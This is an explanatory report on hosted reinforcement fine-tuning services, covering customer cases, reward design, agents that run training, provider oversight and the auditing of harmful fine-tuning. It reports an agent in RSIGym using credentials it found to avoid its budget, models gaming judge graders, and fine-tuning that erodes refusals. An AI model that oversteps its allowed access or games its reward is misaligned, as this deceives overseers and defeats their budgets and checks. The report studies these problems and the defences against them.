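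The choice of measure can also make an improvement look larger than it is. Genspark, which sells research agents, trained the open-weight model Kimi K2 on Fireworks, and the headline gain was a 33 per cent increase in tool calls. An agent that searches more often doesn't necessarily find better answers. Fireworks also says that the model beat a leading closed model at half the cost, which is more relevant, but it gives no scores.

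Academic results usually compare the same model before and after training, which isolates its effect. Researchers at MIT developed self-distillation fine-tuning, in which expert examples guide a model as it learns from its own answers. According to Thinking Machines Lab, which turned the method into a Tinker recipe, it raised the tool-use accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 42.9 to 70.6 per cent. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning reached 63.2 per cent, so the new method accounted for only 7.4 points of the gain. The method uses example answers, so the result doesn't show how much a customer would gain from using a grader. The model is also small and old, so a current one might improve by a different amount.

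### A run that didn't help

Vendors have little reason to publish failures, and customers usually have little reason to announce them. One exception is *Scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for AI forecasting*, in which a developer describes using OpenAI's service to train o4-mini for a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025.

The developer made 979 training examples from 344 questions. Forecast accuracy made up 60 per cent of the reward and reasoning quality 40 per cent. The run cost $1,670 and took nearly 13 hours, and the developer spent about 35 hours on the work. Over 35 tournament questions, the trained system averaged 3.23 points, compared with 4.16 for a bot that used the ordinary o4-mini.

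These numbers don't prove that training made the model worse. The trained model scored 77 points on one question, which alone shifts a 35-question average by 2.2 points, more than twice the gap between the two bots. It also ran in a more complicated system, in which an aggregator combined the forecasts of three teams of agents and stopped once they had converged, while the ordinary o4-mini used a simple pipeline. Either the one question or the difference in systems could explain the result. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) avoids the second problem in its experiments on predicting the speed of GPU programs, by using the same prompt format and tool to score gpt-oss-20b before and after reinforcement learning.

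The individual forecasts are more informative than the average. In one, the models had to estimate the chance that a Metaculus crowd forecast about a tax rule would rise above 5.7 per cent within about two weeks. The trained model found analyses by several law firms showing that Congress had already passed the rule, and it put the chance at 74 per cent. The ordinary o4-mini put it at 15 per cent, and the crowd forecast did not rise above the threshold. The trained model had learned to rely on authoritative sources, but the question was about how other forecasters would behave, which the law firms' analyses did not address. The developer's grader had never scored whether a source was relevant to the question.

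The developer concluded that the time would have been better spent improving the research and the way the system combined forecasts. Mantic's test without research and tools suggests something similar. Some of these improvements are very easy to make. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a survey of bots in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025. Among the winners, the practice most closely linked to a better score was setting a highest and lowest permitted forecast.

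### Do newer general models remove the need?

OpenAI cited the progress of its general models as one reason for closing its service, and some evidence supports that reasoning. In autumn 2025, Mantic's system beat most professional forecasters in a Metaculus competition using general models without fine-tuning. The gpt-oss-120b model that Mantic later trained only narrowly beat Gemini 3 Pro, and eight months after that Mantic published a replacement built on a newer base model. A customer who trains only for accuracy may have to keep retraining to stay ahead of general models.

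General-purpose models can improve slowly on a particular task. Bridgewater found GPT-5.4 only marginally more accurate than GPT-5.2 on its documents, although it cost 43 per cent more. The two releases were close together, so this is weak evidence of a trend, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* covers a longer period. It describes training DeepSeek V3.1, an open-weight model, with tools that imitated the internet as it was on a past date. On 100 questions from a spring 2026 tournament, a few thousand dollars of training improved the model's forecasts by more than the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were the leading forecasting models two years apart. The trained model still fell short of the best systems, which combine elaborate research with forecasts from several models.

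Progress in general models also gives customers better models to train. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the model scores 31 on a broad index of abilities from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while its predecessor, Inkling-Small, scores 13. The company also tested reinforcement fine-tuning of both models on an investment-analysis task that used public data from companies' earnings calls. Inkling 2 Small reached the same level in 75 training steps that Inkling-Small reached in 200, and it finished higher, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026).

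The test was fairly careful. Both models trained on Tinker for 200 steps with the same data and algorithm. The company searched for the best learning rate for each and averaged three runs with different random seeds. But the test covers only one task, and the company that ran it makes both models and sells the training. It shows that a better base model makes fine-tuning quicker. It doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model would beat a stronger general model without fine-tuning.

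The results suggest that training is most likely to improve accuracy when the right answers are private, as they were at Bridgewater. On forecasting, where general models can learn from the same public information, trained models have mostly matched frontier models rather than beaten them. Training has cut running costs more consistently, by a factor of 13.8 for Bridgewater and 15 for Mantic.

Those ratios leave out the cost of the training, the data and the staff, so a customer saves money only after many requests. Suppose a forecast costs 15 cents with a general model and 1 cent with a trained one, and the whole project costs $70,000. The customer breaks even after 500,000 forecasts. If a new general model offers the same accuracy for 5 cents, the saving falls to 4 cents per forecast, and the customer needs 1.75 million forecasts to break even.

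## What skill does a customer still need?

Bridgewater's model beat the best frontier model only after people who understood training had changed the batches, the loss and the reward. Tinker ran the GPUs but made none of those decisions. The table compares what a team does when it trains alone with what each type of service leaves to its customers. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate and the number of answers per question. The environment is whatever the model interacts with during an attempt, such as a set of tools.

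| Task | Training alone | Managed service | Training API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Team | Host | Host |
| Distributed training | Team | Host | Host |
| Algorithm | Team, usually from an open library | Host | Customer, often from a published recipe |
| Hyperparameters | Team | Host's defaults; customer can change a few | Customer |
| Data | Team | Customer | Customer |
| Environment | Team | Customer, where the service allows tools | Customer |
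| Reward | Team | Customer, within the host's types of grader | Customer |
| Evaluation | Team | Host scores the customer's test file; customer judges the answers | Customer |
| Deployment | Team | Host | Host, or customer after downloading the weights |

In Zhu and You's OpenTinker, users similarly define the environments, agents and learning objectives, while the system manages the samplers, checkpoints and model versions.

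Both kinds of service leave the customer responsible for the data, environment, reward and evaluation. This work requires more knowledge of the task than of GPUs. For example, someone who fills in security questionnaires for a living can tell a good answer from a bad one, which an infrastructure engineer probably can't do.

### Choosing a task that training can improve

A customer first decides whether to train at all. OpenAI lists five conditions for a suitable task: experts agree on the answer, one of the available graders can score it, the scores vary, the model already succeeds some of the time, and guessing doesn't earn a high score.

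OpenAI suggests checking whether careful experts independently reach the same answer using only the instructions and information that the model will get. An employee who knows that the company encrypts data in transit might answer "yes" to a question about it, although the written policy doesn't mention it. Training on this label would teach the model to make claims that the policy doesn't support. Two colleagues could test for this problem by labelling the same 50 questions from the policy alone. If they disagree on ten, a model that learned one colleague's labels perfectly would still be wrong on one question in five according to the other's labels.

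The limits on grading depend on the service. OpenAI's service did not accept human scorers, fine-tuned judges or judge models from other companies, and no single grader could both run a program and have a model comment on the result. A training API has none of these limits because the customer's own code computes the reward.

The conditions about varied scores and existing success matter because a question on which every answer earns the same reward contributes nothing to the update. Suppose the model answers each question eight times, with probability p of being right each time, and the grader gives 1 or 0. The chance that a question contributes is

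1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The table applies the formula to a job the size of OpenAI's logged example, which ran for 20 steps and scored about 500 answers in each. At eight answers per question, that is about 1,250 groups of answers.

| Model's success rate before training | Chance that a group contributes | Contributing groups out of 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 10 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 97 |
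| 5% | 34% | 421 |
| 25% | 90% | 1,125 |
| 50% | 99% | 1,240 |
| 95% | 34% | 421 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

At a success rate of 0 per cent, every advantage is 0 and the weights don't move, but the customer still pays about $400 at OpenAI's rates. At 0.1 per cent, about ten groups contribute, each with one right answer at +0.875 and seven wrong ones at −0.125. Training can start from there because each success makes the next more likely, but very slowly.

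A small trial before training may not show which of these rows applies. Microsoft recommends first testing the base model on 10 to 100 examples and improving the prompt as far as possible. But a model with a true success rate of 1 per cent, trying 100 questions once each, would fail them all about 37 per cent of the time and could look hopeless. Asking each question eight times would almost always produce a few successes.

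If the model really does always fail, the customer can start with supervised fine-tuning, as AWS advises, or try easier questions or partial credit.

Lucky guesses weaken the training signal. Suppose four of the eight attempts read the policy carefully and are right 90 per cent of the time, while the other four guess. On a yes-or-no question, half the guesses are right, so the average reward is 0.7. Careful attempts average 0.2 above that and guesses 0.2 below, and more than a third of the rewarded answers are lucky guesses. With ten possible answers, the average reward falls to 0.5, the gap between careful attempts and guesses doubles, and only a tenth of the rewarded answers are lucky. For this reason OpenAI suggests splitting broad categories into narrower ones or replacing multiple choice with open-ended answers.

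### When the model satisfies the grader and not the customer

Reward hacking can begin by chance, when the model produces an answer that scores well without doing the task. Each update then makes that kind of answer more common.

One early user of OpenAI's service trained o4-mini to write jokes on set topics. A judge model scored each joke for humour and for relevance, and the reward was the product of the two scores, with a penalty for long jokes. The trained model wrote jokes stuffed with topical terms. One joke about machine ethics mentioned Asimov's laws, deontic logic and an engineering standard. The user didn't find the jokes very funny and suspected that the judge rated such lists of terms as highly relevant. The reward had risen only a little by then, so the problem wasn't visible from the scores alone.

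*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a team that combined several rewards to train a model to decline unanswerable questions while staying good at mathematics and general knowledge. For the general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o compared the model's answer with the correct one, following a long marking prompt full of examples. The model learned to exploit this judge, and the team discovered the behaviour as an anomaly in a larger set of experiments. After the team switched to a simpler judge, the behaviour did not return with any model, mix of data or prompt they tried.

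Reward hacking doesn't always appear, even when researchers try to produce it. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, built to study the behaviour. Reinforcement learning produced less reward hacking in Qwen 3 models than the group expected. In supervised experiments, gpt-oss models carried cheating over from one coding problem to the next much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. Bedrock and Tinker offer both families, so the choice of base model may affect how closely a customer has to watch a run.

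Customers can notice the problem in several ways. OpenAI's service reported each grader's score as well as the total. Suppose the questionnaire's verdict score stays at 0.6 throughout the run while the explanation score climbs from 0.5 to 0.8. The total rises from 0.55 to 0.70, which looks like progress, but the model gets as many verdicts wrong as before. A sharp change in the length of the model's reasoning also shows that its behaviour has shifted, though the shift may be harmless.

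For models that use tools, Microsoft warns that a call can pass a pattern check and still make the wrong request. It recommends that graders require the important intermediate steps, such as looking up a record before changing it, and that customers test on varied real inputs held out of training. This work takes little mathematics, but it does require someone who knows the task well enough to read 50 answers and notice a problem.

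### What users found difficult

Most published accounts come from people who already knew a good deal, and the first users of Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker were also knowledgeable. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) is a worked example for developers who already know the company's interfaces and understand the basics of the method.

The early user who trained the joke model found OpenAI's documentation and interface reasonable, but experimenting was slow. Almost the smallest possible job, with 14 training prompts and six validation prompts, took two hours. The training itself should have needed about 20 minutes, and the rest went on checks, set-up and warm-up. The default limit was four jobs a day, even for accounts in the highest spending tier. These constraints are harder on a beginner who learns by trial and error than on an expert who gets the grader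 nearly right at the first attempt.

Zhang, who connected the Agent-lightning framework to Tinker, gives the most detailed account of the work a training API leaves to the customer. Zhang had previously used VERL, an open-source training library that runs on a team's own GPUs. Connecting outside agents to VERL required changing its internal code, and new versions often broke the changes. VERL also ran out of memory while serving a 4-billion-parameter model on an 80-gigabyte GPU, and Zhang never worked out why. With Tinker, Zhang had no GPUs to manage and could replace the part of the loop that collects rollouts.

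Zhang first tested the connection with a three-hour number game, then moved on to a harder task, a version of Twenty Questions in which a Qwen model asks the questions and GPT-5 mini answers them. Building the first version took about a day, and refining it took two or three more. Zhang generated 200 nouns with ChatGPT's help, checked them by hand and set aside 40 for validation.

The settings from the number game didn't work. Zhang raised the learning rate after reading that LoRA needs a higher one, but the training still failed. Zhang then searched over six settings, including the learning rate, the loss and the size of the adapter, with 324 possible combinations. Each run took two to four hours, and Zhang could run two or three at once, which allows 12 to 36 runs a day. The search lasted a little over a day, so it covered only a small part of the grid. One of the six settings, the random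 seed, changes only the randomness in a run, yet it had a major effect on the results. With 40 validation nouns, a single game changes the score by 2.5 percentage points, so some of the settings that looked best had probably been lucky.

With the chosen settings, the 4-billion-parameter model's score on the validation nouns rose from about 10 per cent to between 50 and 60 per cent. The 30-billion-parameter model's score swung widely, peaked near 65 per cent and then declined. Zhang read transcripts and found that, late in the larger model's training, nearly every reply contained the same stock phrase about being ready to give a great answer. Zhang suspects that this is why the model stopped improving.

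Zhang could have got much of the gain without any training. The untrained small model scored 14.5 per cent alone and over 50 per cent with a search tool. GPT-4.1 stood in for the search engine, so part of the improvement came from the larger model's knowledge. Still, a customer who went straight to training would have missed how much a tool could do. Training with the tool switched on took nearly two hours per step, and accuracy fell.

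The Tinker run cost about $250, and a roughly comparable VERL run, which trained a different model, cost about $110. The free trial covered the failed runs and the search for settings, which other customers would have to budget for.

### Recipes and documentation for coding agents

Providers now publish much of what Zhang had to work out. The Tinker cookbook has recipes for mathematics, code, search agents, forecasting, image classification and training with several models at once. Customers contributed some of the ideas. The forecasting recipe, for example, followed work by Tinker's research grantees and early customers.

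Recipes help most when a customer's task resembles the example. They provide a working loop and sensible starting values, which might have saved Zhang some of the search. A customer must still decide what to reward in a new task. Mantic's effort on its second forecasting model went largely into generating questions and building fast search tools, according to Thinking Machines, and no general recipe could have supplied either.

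The cookbook also includes instructions and documentation for coding agents. A customer can give these to an agent and ask it to write the training loop, so the customer may not need to know the four calls. Fireworks AI went further with its conversational agent for product teams, which also formats the data, tries several hyperparameter settings, writes the tests and deploys the result. The company says the bottleneck is usually the difficulty of connecting systems and the speed of iteration, and rarely the algorithm.

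If an agent writes the tests and the customer's description leaves something out, the tests will probably leave it out too, and the model will still pass them.

### Agents that run the training themselves

Agents can now run a training project from start to finish. In a July 2026 demonstration by Thinking Machines, its Inkling model fine-tuned itself through Tinker in about 27 minutes and then switched to the new version.

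The company gave its successor, Inkling 2 Small, a harder test in November. Proximal, an AI data company, built a task in which the agent had to fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B to forecast series of numbers such as weather readings and visits to Wikipedia pages. 凤凰网 reports that the agent had 12 hours and $500 to spend on Tinker. It finished in 4 hours and 17 minutes, having spent $426. On data from August and September not used in training, the fine-tuned model's prediction error was about 15 per cent lower than the base model's.

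The agent began by writing an evaluation and preparing the training examples. It noticed that eight forecasts meant to be independent shared a random seed, and fixed this. It then compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement fine-tuning. Reinforcement fine-tuning made the forecasts overconfident and lowered the score, so the agent abandoned it, added more recent data and submitted a model trained with supervised fine-tuning.

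This is good evidence that an agent can diagnose a failing run, a skill that beginners usually lack, but weak evidence about reinforcement fine-tuning, which the agent tried and dropped. The task was also unusually convenient because each day's weather provides the right answer, so nobody had to decide what a good forecast was. The 15 per cent gain is over an untrained 4-billion-parameter model, so it may be a poor guide to how the result compares with ordinary forecasting software.

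Broader tests of agents have used rented or shared GPUs instead of a hosted service. *PostTrainBench* (2026) measures how much an agent can improve a small model within a fixed time. In March 2026, the best agent's models averaged 23.2 per cent across the benchmark's tests, compared with 51.1 per cent for the versions that the models' developers had trained. Scores have since risen, although the benchmark has also changed. In November, the models that Thinking Machines Lab compared scored between 30.5 and 36.8 per cent on version 1.2.

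Some of the shortfall comes from engineering. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ready-made tools for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. With these tools, GPT-5.4's score on PostTrainBench rose from 23.21 to 26.94, and the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained about twice as much, rising from 12.13 to 19.58. If people are like agents in this respect, hosting helps less skilled customers most.

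Removing the engineering work doesn't close the gap, however. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 attempts by agents, which averaged 3.8 training runs and 13.8 evaluations per attempt. The agents reliably carried out their chosen strategies and improved on the base model on every benchmark. In one attempt, Claude Code raised a model's score on school mathematics from 10 to 65 per cent within four hours. The paper concludes that execution is not the main constraint and that improving it would add little.

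### RSIGym: research agents on Tinker

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents directly on a hosted service. Each agent worked in a container with no GPU and could send training jobs to Tinker, ask stronger models for example answers, run evaluations and open sandboxes. Every call drew on a budget of $500 per benchmark.

The agents all started from the same system, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and a minimal harness. A harness is the program around a model that gives it tools and instructions and decides when to stop. An agent could change the training data, the training settings and the harness. Meng and colleagues measured the result on five benchmarks, then calculated how much of the possible improvement the agent had achieved:

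share of gap closed = (final score − starting score) ÷ (1 − starting score)

The table gives the scores in per cent. The last two columns show the average share of the gap closed and the total spent on all five benchmarks.

| Research agent | Software repair | Command-line tasks | Competition mathematics | Science questions | Office and science tasks | Gap closed | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
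| Starting system | 17.7 | 10.5 | 31.7 | 51.3 | 1.7 | | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.3 | 27.0 | 97.8 | 83.3 | 21.2 | 48% | $1,910 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.7 | 21.7 | 95.6 | 85.3 | 9.5 | 45% | $2,084 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.3 | 21.0 | 87.8 | 83.3 | 15.7 | 43% | $1,096 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.7 | 22.1 | 88.3 | 84.3 | 20.4 | 41% | $1,343 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.7 | 22.1 | 88.9 | 81.0 | 8.7 | 33% | $862 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 19.7 | 17.6 | 82.8 | 50.3 | 22.1 | 21% | $162 |

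These are large gains for a few hundred dollars per benchmark, but probably less than half of the improvement came from training. When Opus 5 could change only the training data, the model succeeded on 6 more of 300 software repair attempts and 5 fewer of 267 command-line attempts. When Opus 5 could change only the harness, using a related Qwen model, scores on the two benchmarks rose by 17 and 12 points. Typical harness changes made the model check its edits, recover from cut-off output or take a vote among several answers.

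Meng and colleagues also compared ten pairs of candidates. Both candidates in a pair used the same harness, but one had more training, and that one did worse in eight of the pairs. The tests were small, and training did help in some cases. DeepSeek's first model for software repair produced garbled tool calls. The agent then trained a new one on 227 example attempts, and the new model's development score was 60.0 per cent, compared with 34.4 per cent for the untrained model in the same harness.

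The agents failed in ways a human beginner might. In a run without internet access, Opus 5 prepared data that mixed the model's reasoning into its replies, and the trained models learned not to reason. The agent found and corrected the cause, but after 11 hours and $469 its final model scored 7.9 per cent, below the starting model's 10.5. In another run, Qwen3.8-27B tried to improve itself and chose between candidates by their scores on six tasks. The best candidate raised the score on those tasks from 58 to 75 per cent, but on all 37 tasks the score went from 56.7 to 56.3.

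Agents also need supervision. In one run, Opus 5 found credentials in its container whose use didn't count against its budget, and it sent test requests to confirm that its balance stayed the same. A monitoring agent reported this, and the researchers stopped the run and left it out of the results.

The scores are a limited measure of skill because each setting was run only once and the agents saw the benchmark tasks during development, although they weren't allowed to train on them. The training service takes a dataset and an optional loss function, and in the runs that Meng and colleagues describe in detail, the models learned from example attempts. So RSIGym, like the $426 run, doesn't show an agent succeeding at reinforcement fine-tuning through a hosted service.

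### Has the barrier fallen, or moved?

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the market for custom models was small because no platform made training reliable, fast and cheap enough, and that Tinker has changed this. The evidence supports the company on the engineering. Zhang avoided the memory errors and didn't have to rewrite VERL, and RSIGym's agents trained a 35-billion-parameter model from containers without GPUs.

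Microsoft points to the other difficulty, designing the grader, which it calls "the primary driver of RFT success" (RFT is reinforcement fine-tuning). It tells customers to spend a disproportionate share of their effort there. On this view, the barrier has moved from engineering to reward design. The cases mostly support this. The forecasting developer whose o4-mini run disappointed had a working service, but the grader ignored whether sources were relevant. Bridgewater had to correct its labels before training on them could work.

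Hosting removes the barrier of running the training, but reward design remains about as hard as it is for a team that trains on its own. Reward design matters more now because far more people can get to the point of needing to do it.

How much skill a customer still needs depends on where the right answers come from. If they come from real events or automatic checks, as with weather, share prices or a program that passes its tests, a customer with a coding agent and a few hundred dollars can probably get a better model without understanding the algorithm. Agents have already shown they can prepare data, find faults and abandon a method that isn't working. If the answers exist only in experts' judgement, someone has to get those experts to agree, write down what they agree on and keep reading the model's output. No agent in these tests had to do that, because the score always came from a benchmark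 or a recorded outcome.

How well people without experience training models do on these services is still unknown. There appears to be no controlled study comparing novices who used a hosted service with a group who worked without one. The published successes come from companies with specialists, often working closely with the provider, and novices who gave up have little reason to write about it. A useful study would give beginners and experienced engineers the same tasks, budget and coding agent, and include a task that required them to design the reward themselves.

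## What can a provider see, and how good are its checks?

The grader largely determines what a model learns from reinforcement, so a provider that wants to catch harmful training needs some idea of what the grader rewards. In a managed service, the provider usually has the prompts, the grader and every answer. With a training API, it has the text the model reads and writes, with numbers attached to the tokens, but the grader and the tools can stay on the customer's computer.

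### The same harmless job under two services

In OpenAI's published questionnaire example, the customer's job request contains the grader, including the full marking instructions for GPT-4o. A reviewer could read the request in a few minutes and know what the customer wanted before the model wrote any answers. OpenAI also stored the prompts, answers and scores from every validation step, so a reviewer could compare the results with the request.

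A customer who trained a similar model on Tinker would send each question as tokens, which Thinking Machines Lab can easily turn back into text. The company's GPUs would generate the eight answers. The customer's computer would then score them and send back an advantage of +0.75 for each token of the two answers that chose "needs review" and −0.25 for each token of the other six.

| What the provider holds | Managed job at OpenAI | Training run on Tinker |
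|---|---|---|
| Question | Yes | Yes, as tokens |
| Correct verdict | Yes | No |
| Scoring rule | Yes, in full | No |
| Model's answers | Yes | Yes |
| Scores | One per grader, and the total | Advantages only |

A reviewer could still learn a lot from the Tinker run. The advantages show that training favours "needs review" on this question, and after a few hundred questions the reviewer might guess that the verdicts have to match a written policy. The customer's aims are harder to guess when the reward combines several of them. Suppose the customer deducts 0.2 for a long explanation, and one of the two correct answers is too long. The advantages become +0.775 for the short correct answer, +0.575 for the long one and −0.225 for each incorrect answer. The reviewer can't tell whether the second answer lost points for being long, vague or impolite. The numbers also don't show whether the model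 is meant to help a supplier answer clients' questionnaires, for example, or help a client check suppliers' answers.

A provider can't see the formula for a customer's custom loss, but it can tell which way the loss pushes the model. In the earlier example with a better and a worse answer, the signs of the numbers sent to the provider show which answer the customer preferred.

When a customer uses an API to train an agent that repairs software, the provider sees only a transcript of commands and output. It can't be sure whether the files belong to a practice project or a working system. It also has to guess whether a reward came from passing tests or from something else.

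Managed services differ in how much of the scoring rule they hold. Microsoft's (2026) example request for o4-mini contains the grader, as OpenAI's does. If the customer uses the preview endpoint grader, however, Microsoft receives only a score and knows as little about the rule as Thinking Machines Lab does. Amazon and Google host the grader's code, but on Lambda and Cloud Run, general computing services that customers use for many other programs.

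Having the scoring rule matters because nobody can read all the answers. In OpenAI's logged job, the model wrote about 1.7 million tokens per step, or 34 million over 20 steps. A person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 1,700 hours to read it all, so software has to do most of the reviewing, and people can look only at what it selects.

### Checking the customer and the data

OpenAI's first check was on the customer. When it opened reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini, it admitted only "verified organizations", according to its *Fine-tuning updates*. Someone on the account had to upload pictures of an identity document and of their face. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* reports that its author did this and was approved immediately, which suggests that OpenAI compared the face with the document and didn't ask what the customer planned to train. This check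 makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another name, but it can't show whether a job is harmful. OpenAI describes verification as only one part of eligibility, and some products have further requirements.

OpenAI then screened the training and test files, and a file that passed could go into later jobs without another wait. Microsoft's service works much the same way. According to its March 2025 documentation, a job fails if the training data contain harmful content above a set severity level. The customer gets a message naming the types of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and pays nothing for the failed job.

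Screening the file covers less in reinforcement fine-tuning than in supervised fine-tuning, because the model writes the answers it learns from and the grader decides which ones are rewarded. Someone could use the questionnaire file unchanged with a grader that gives 1 to every "yes". This would train the model to assure clients that the company meets every requirement, and screening the file would not reveal it. OpenAI's guide describes screening for the two files but mentions none for the grader.

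On Tinker, the same dishonest grader would be visible in the advantages, because "yes" would get the higher advantage on every question with mixed answers. Each batch looks ordinary by itself, so detecting the grader would require software that compares advantages across many questions.

### Testing the finished model

After training, OpenAI tested the model in 13 categories of harmful content. The table groups them by subject.

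| Subject | Categories |
|---|---|
| Violence and threats | Violence; threatening harassment |
| Hate | Hate; threatening hate |
| Sex | Sexual content; sexual content involving minors |
| Self-harm | Instructions or encouragement; statements of intent |
| Advice | Instructions for illicit acts; other advice that breaks OpenAI's policies |
| Data and ideology | Sensitive data; highly sensitive data; propaganda |

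Each category had its own pass threshold. If too many of the tested answers failed in any category, OpenAI blocked the model from deployment and told the customer which categories it had failed. The customer could then change the training data and try again. OpenAI also screened the checkpoint it saved whenever a customer paused a job, so customers could not skip the tests by pausing.

OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds, the number of test questions or the number of models that have failed, so outsiders can't judge how strict the tests are. If the tests blocked one model in ten, for example, that would suggest either that many customers attempt harmful training or that the tests block many harmless models.

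All 13 categories concern what a model writes, such as illicit instructions on how to shoplift. None covers what an agent does with its tools, such as deleting records or hiding a failed test. The categories were a reasonable fit for o4-mini answering single questions, but they would be a poor fit for the long agent tasks that training APIs make possible.

Microsoft also tests each finished model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. Both companies keep the weights and serve the models themselves, so they can block any model that fails.

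### What Tinker's terms allow

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) give the company "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor Tinker customers' use and content, by software or by hand. The company can therefore read a customer's data to look for abuse, but the terms don't require any particular amount of checking. The company also reserves the right to remove content. It last revised the terms on 10 January, and they were still on its site in September.

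The acceptable-use policy attached to the terms bans illegal uses, fraud, the promotion of violence or hatred, and anything else the company considers harmful. Much of the rest protects the business by banning scraping, reselling access and building competing products. The policy doesn't mention weapons or the removal of a model's safeguards, although the clause on harmful uses is broad enough to cover both.

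Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), dated 15 July, is much more specific. It bans help with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, attacks on power grids and water systems, and malicious code. It also bans disabling a model's safeguards to produce banned content. But it covers only the company's own models, such as Inkling. A customer who trains a Qwen or Kimi model on the same GPUs is bound by the general policy and the model developer's licence, to which Thinking Machines Lab isn't a party.

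For sanctions, the terms rely on the customer's own statements. Each customer confirms that it isn't on American or similar foreign sanctions lists, that no listed party owns half or more of it, that it isn't in a country under a comprehensive embargo, and that it has no prohibited end use. The terms don't require an identity document.

The company can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer's use breaks the policy, creates a security risk or may be fraudulent. It can also end the agreement at any time by written notice. Customers then normally have 30 days to export their data and stored weights, unless they lost access for breaking the rules.

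These powers are enough to stop a harmful run once someone has found it. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues for hosted training partly because a provider that keeps the weights can monitor use, maintain safeguards and withdraw access. This argument holds for models that customers can train but not download, but is weaker for the open-weight models that Tinker mostly offers, because a customer may already have downloaded the weights.

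Like OpenAI's guide, the Tinker terms don't give the number of refused jobs or suspended accounts. They also don't commit the company to any particular screening of data or testing of finished models, though it may do some anyway.

### Training can weaken safeguards by accident

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can weaken those refusals even when the customer doesn't intend it. Researchers have known this since at least 2023, and Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) described the problem for policymakers. The early experiments used models such as GPT-3.5, and newer models still show the effect.

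Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, trained five GPT models on harmless data through OpenAI's service. After training on texts in Kashmiri, a language with little training material, one model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Its replies were neither very helpful nor coherent, so they would have been of little use to a misuser.

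A grader can cause the same problem. Suppose the questionnaire model refuses a client's question about how the company tests its defences against intruders, because the question mentions attacks. The refusal matches no permitted verdict and scores 0, while answers score higher. Training then makes the model less likely to refuse, and nothing in the reward limits this change to questionnaires. A customer who tests the model only on questionnaires would not see the effect on other requests.

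Safeguards that wear off in this way remain an unsolved problem. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines Lab asks for ways to make them survive both deliberate removal and ordinary continued training. The company assumed that someone would remove the refusals from its own Inkling models, so it trained versions that complied with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and hacking tasks. It reports that they did no better than existing open-weight models. This test is useful because it measures what someone misusing the model would gain, but the company has to repeat it for every stronger model because the result depends on the base model's capability.

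Training a model on bad answers in one field can also make it behave badly in others. Egler and colleagues' study includes two models trained on insecure code, because earlier researchers had found that such training could make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that the effect also occurs under reinforcement learning, when a grader rewards a reasoning model for wrong answers in a narrow field.

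This finding matters for ordinary customers because a faulty grader also rewards wrong answers. The studies rewarded bad answers deliberately and consistently, so a grader that is wrong one time in ten may not have the same effect. Still, the finding is a reason to test a trained model on subjects outside its task, as OpenAI did with its 13 categories.

### How often an AI auditor catches harmful training

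Egler and colleagues measured detection under conditions close to a real service. They built eight harmful models using published methods and OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning service, and all eight got past the existing defences. They then gave an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, the training data and the model before and after training, and asked it for a risk score from 0 to 10. The auditor examined each of the eight harmful models and five harmless ones 20 times with each set of tools.

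The table shows how many harmful models the auditor caught at an alarm threshold that gave false alarms in about 1 per cent of audits of harmless models.

| What the auditor could use | Harmful models caught |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard safety test | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Data, questions and the standard test | 35.6% |
| Data, questions and a safety test adapted to the data | 47.7% |
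| All of these tools, except that the adapted test replaces the standard one, with summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

A safety test alone missed four in five of the harmful models, because many of them misbehaved only in particular circumstances. The training data helped the auditor identify those circumstances. OpenAI's 13-category check also tests the finished model, so this result is a reason to doubt that it would catch a careful attacker. However, OpenAI's private test questions may be better than the benchmark in the study.

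Screening each example separately did even worse. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in most of the harmful datasets, but it flagged 10.75 per cent of the examples in HelpSteer, a harmless public dataset. Such checks are inherently limited because a dataset can be harmful as a whole even if every example is harmless.

The 56.2 per cent figure is uncertain because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means one false alarm. Those audits also covered only five models, which can't represent the variety of jobs that real customers submit. When the team allowed no false alarms, the auditor with every tool caught 6.2 per cent. A second-stage auditor that read ten earlier reports, using only the data and questions to the models, did better, catching 49.4 per cent with no false alarms in 100 audits. But a method with a true false-alarm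 rate of 3 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising none in 100 audits.

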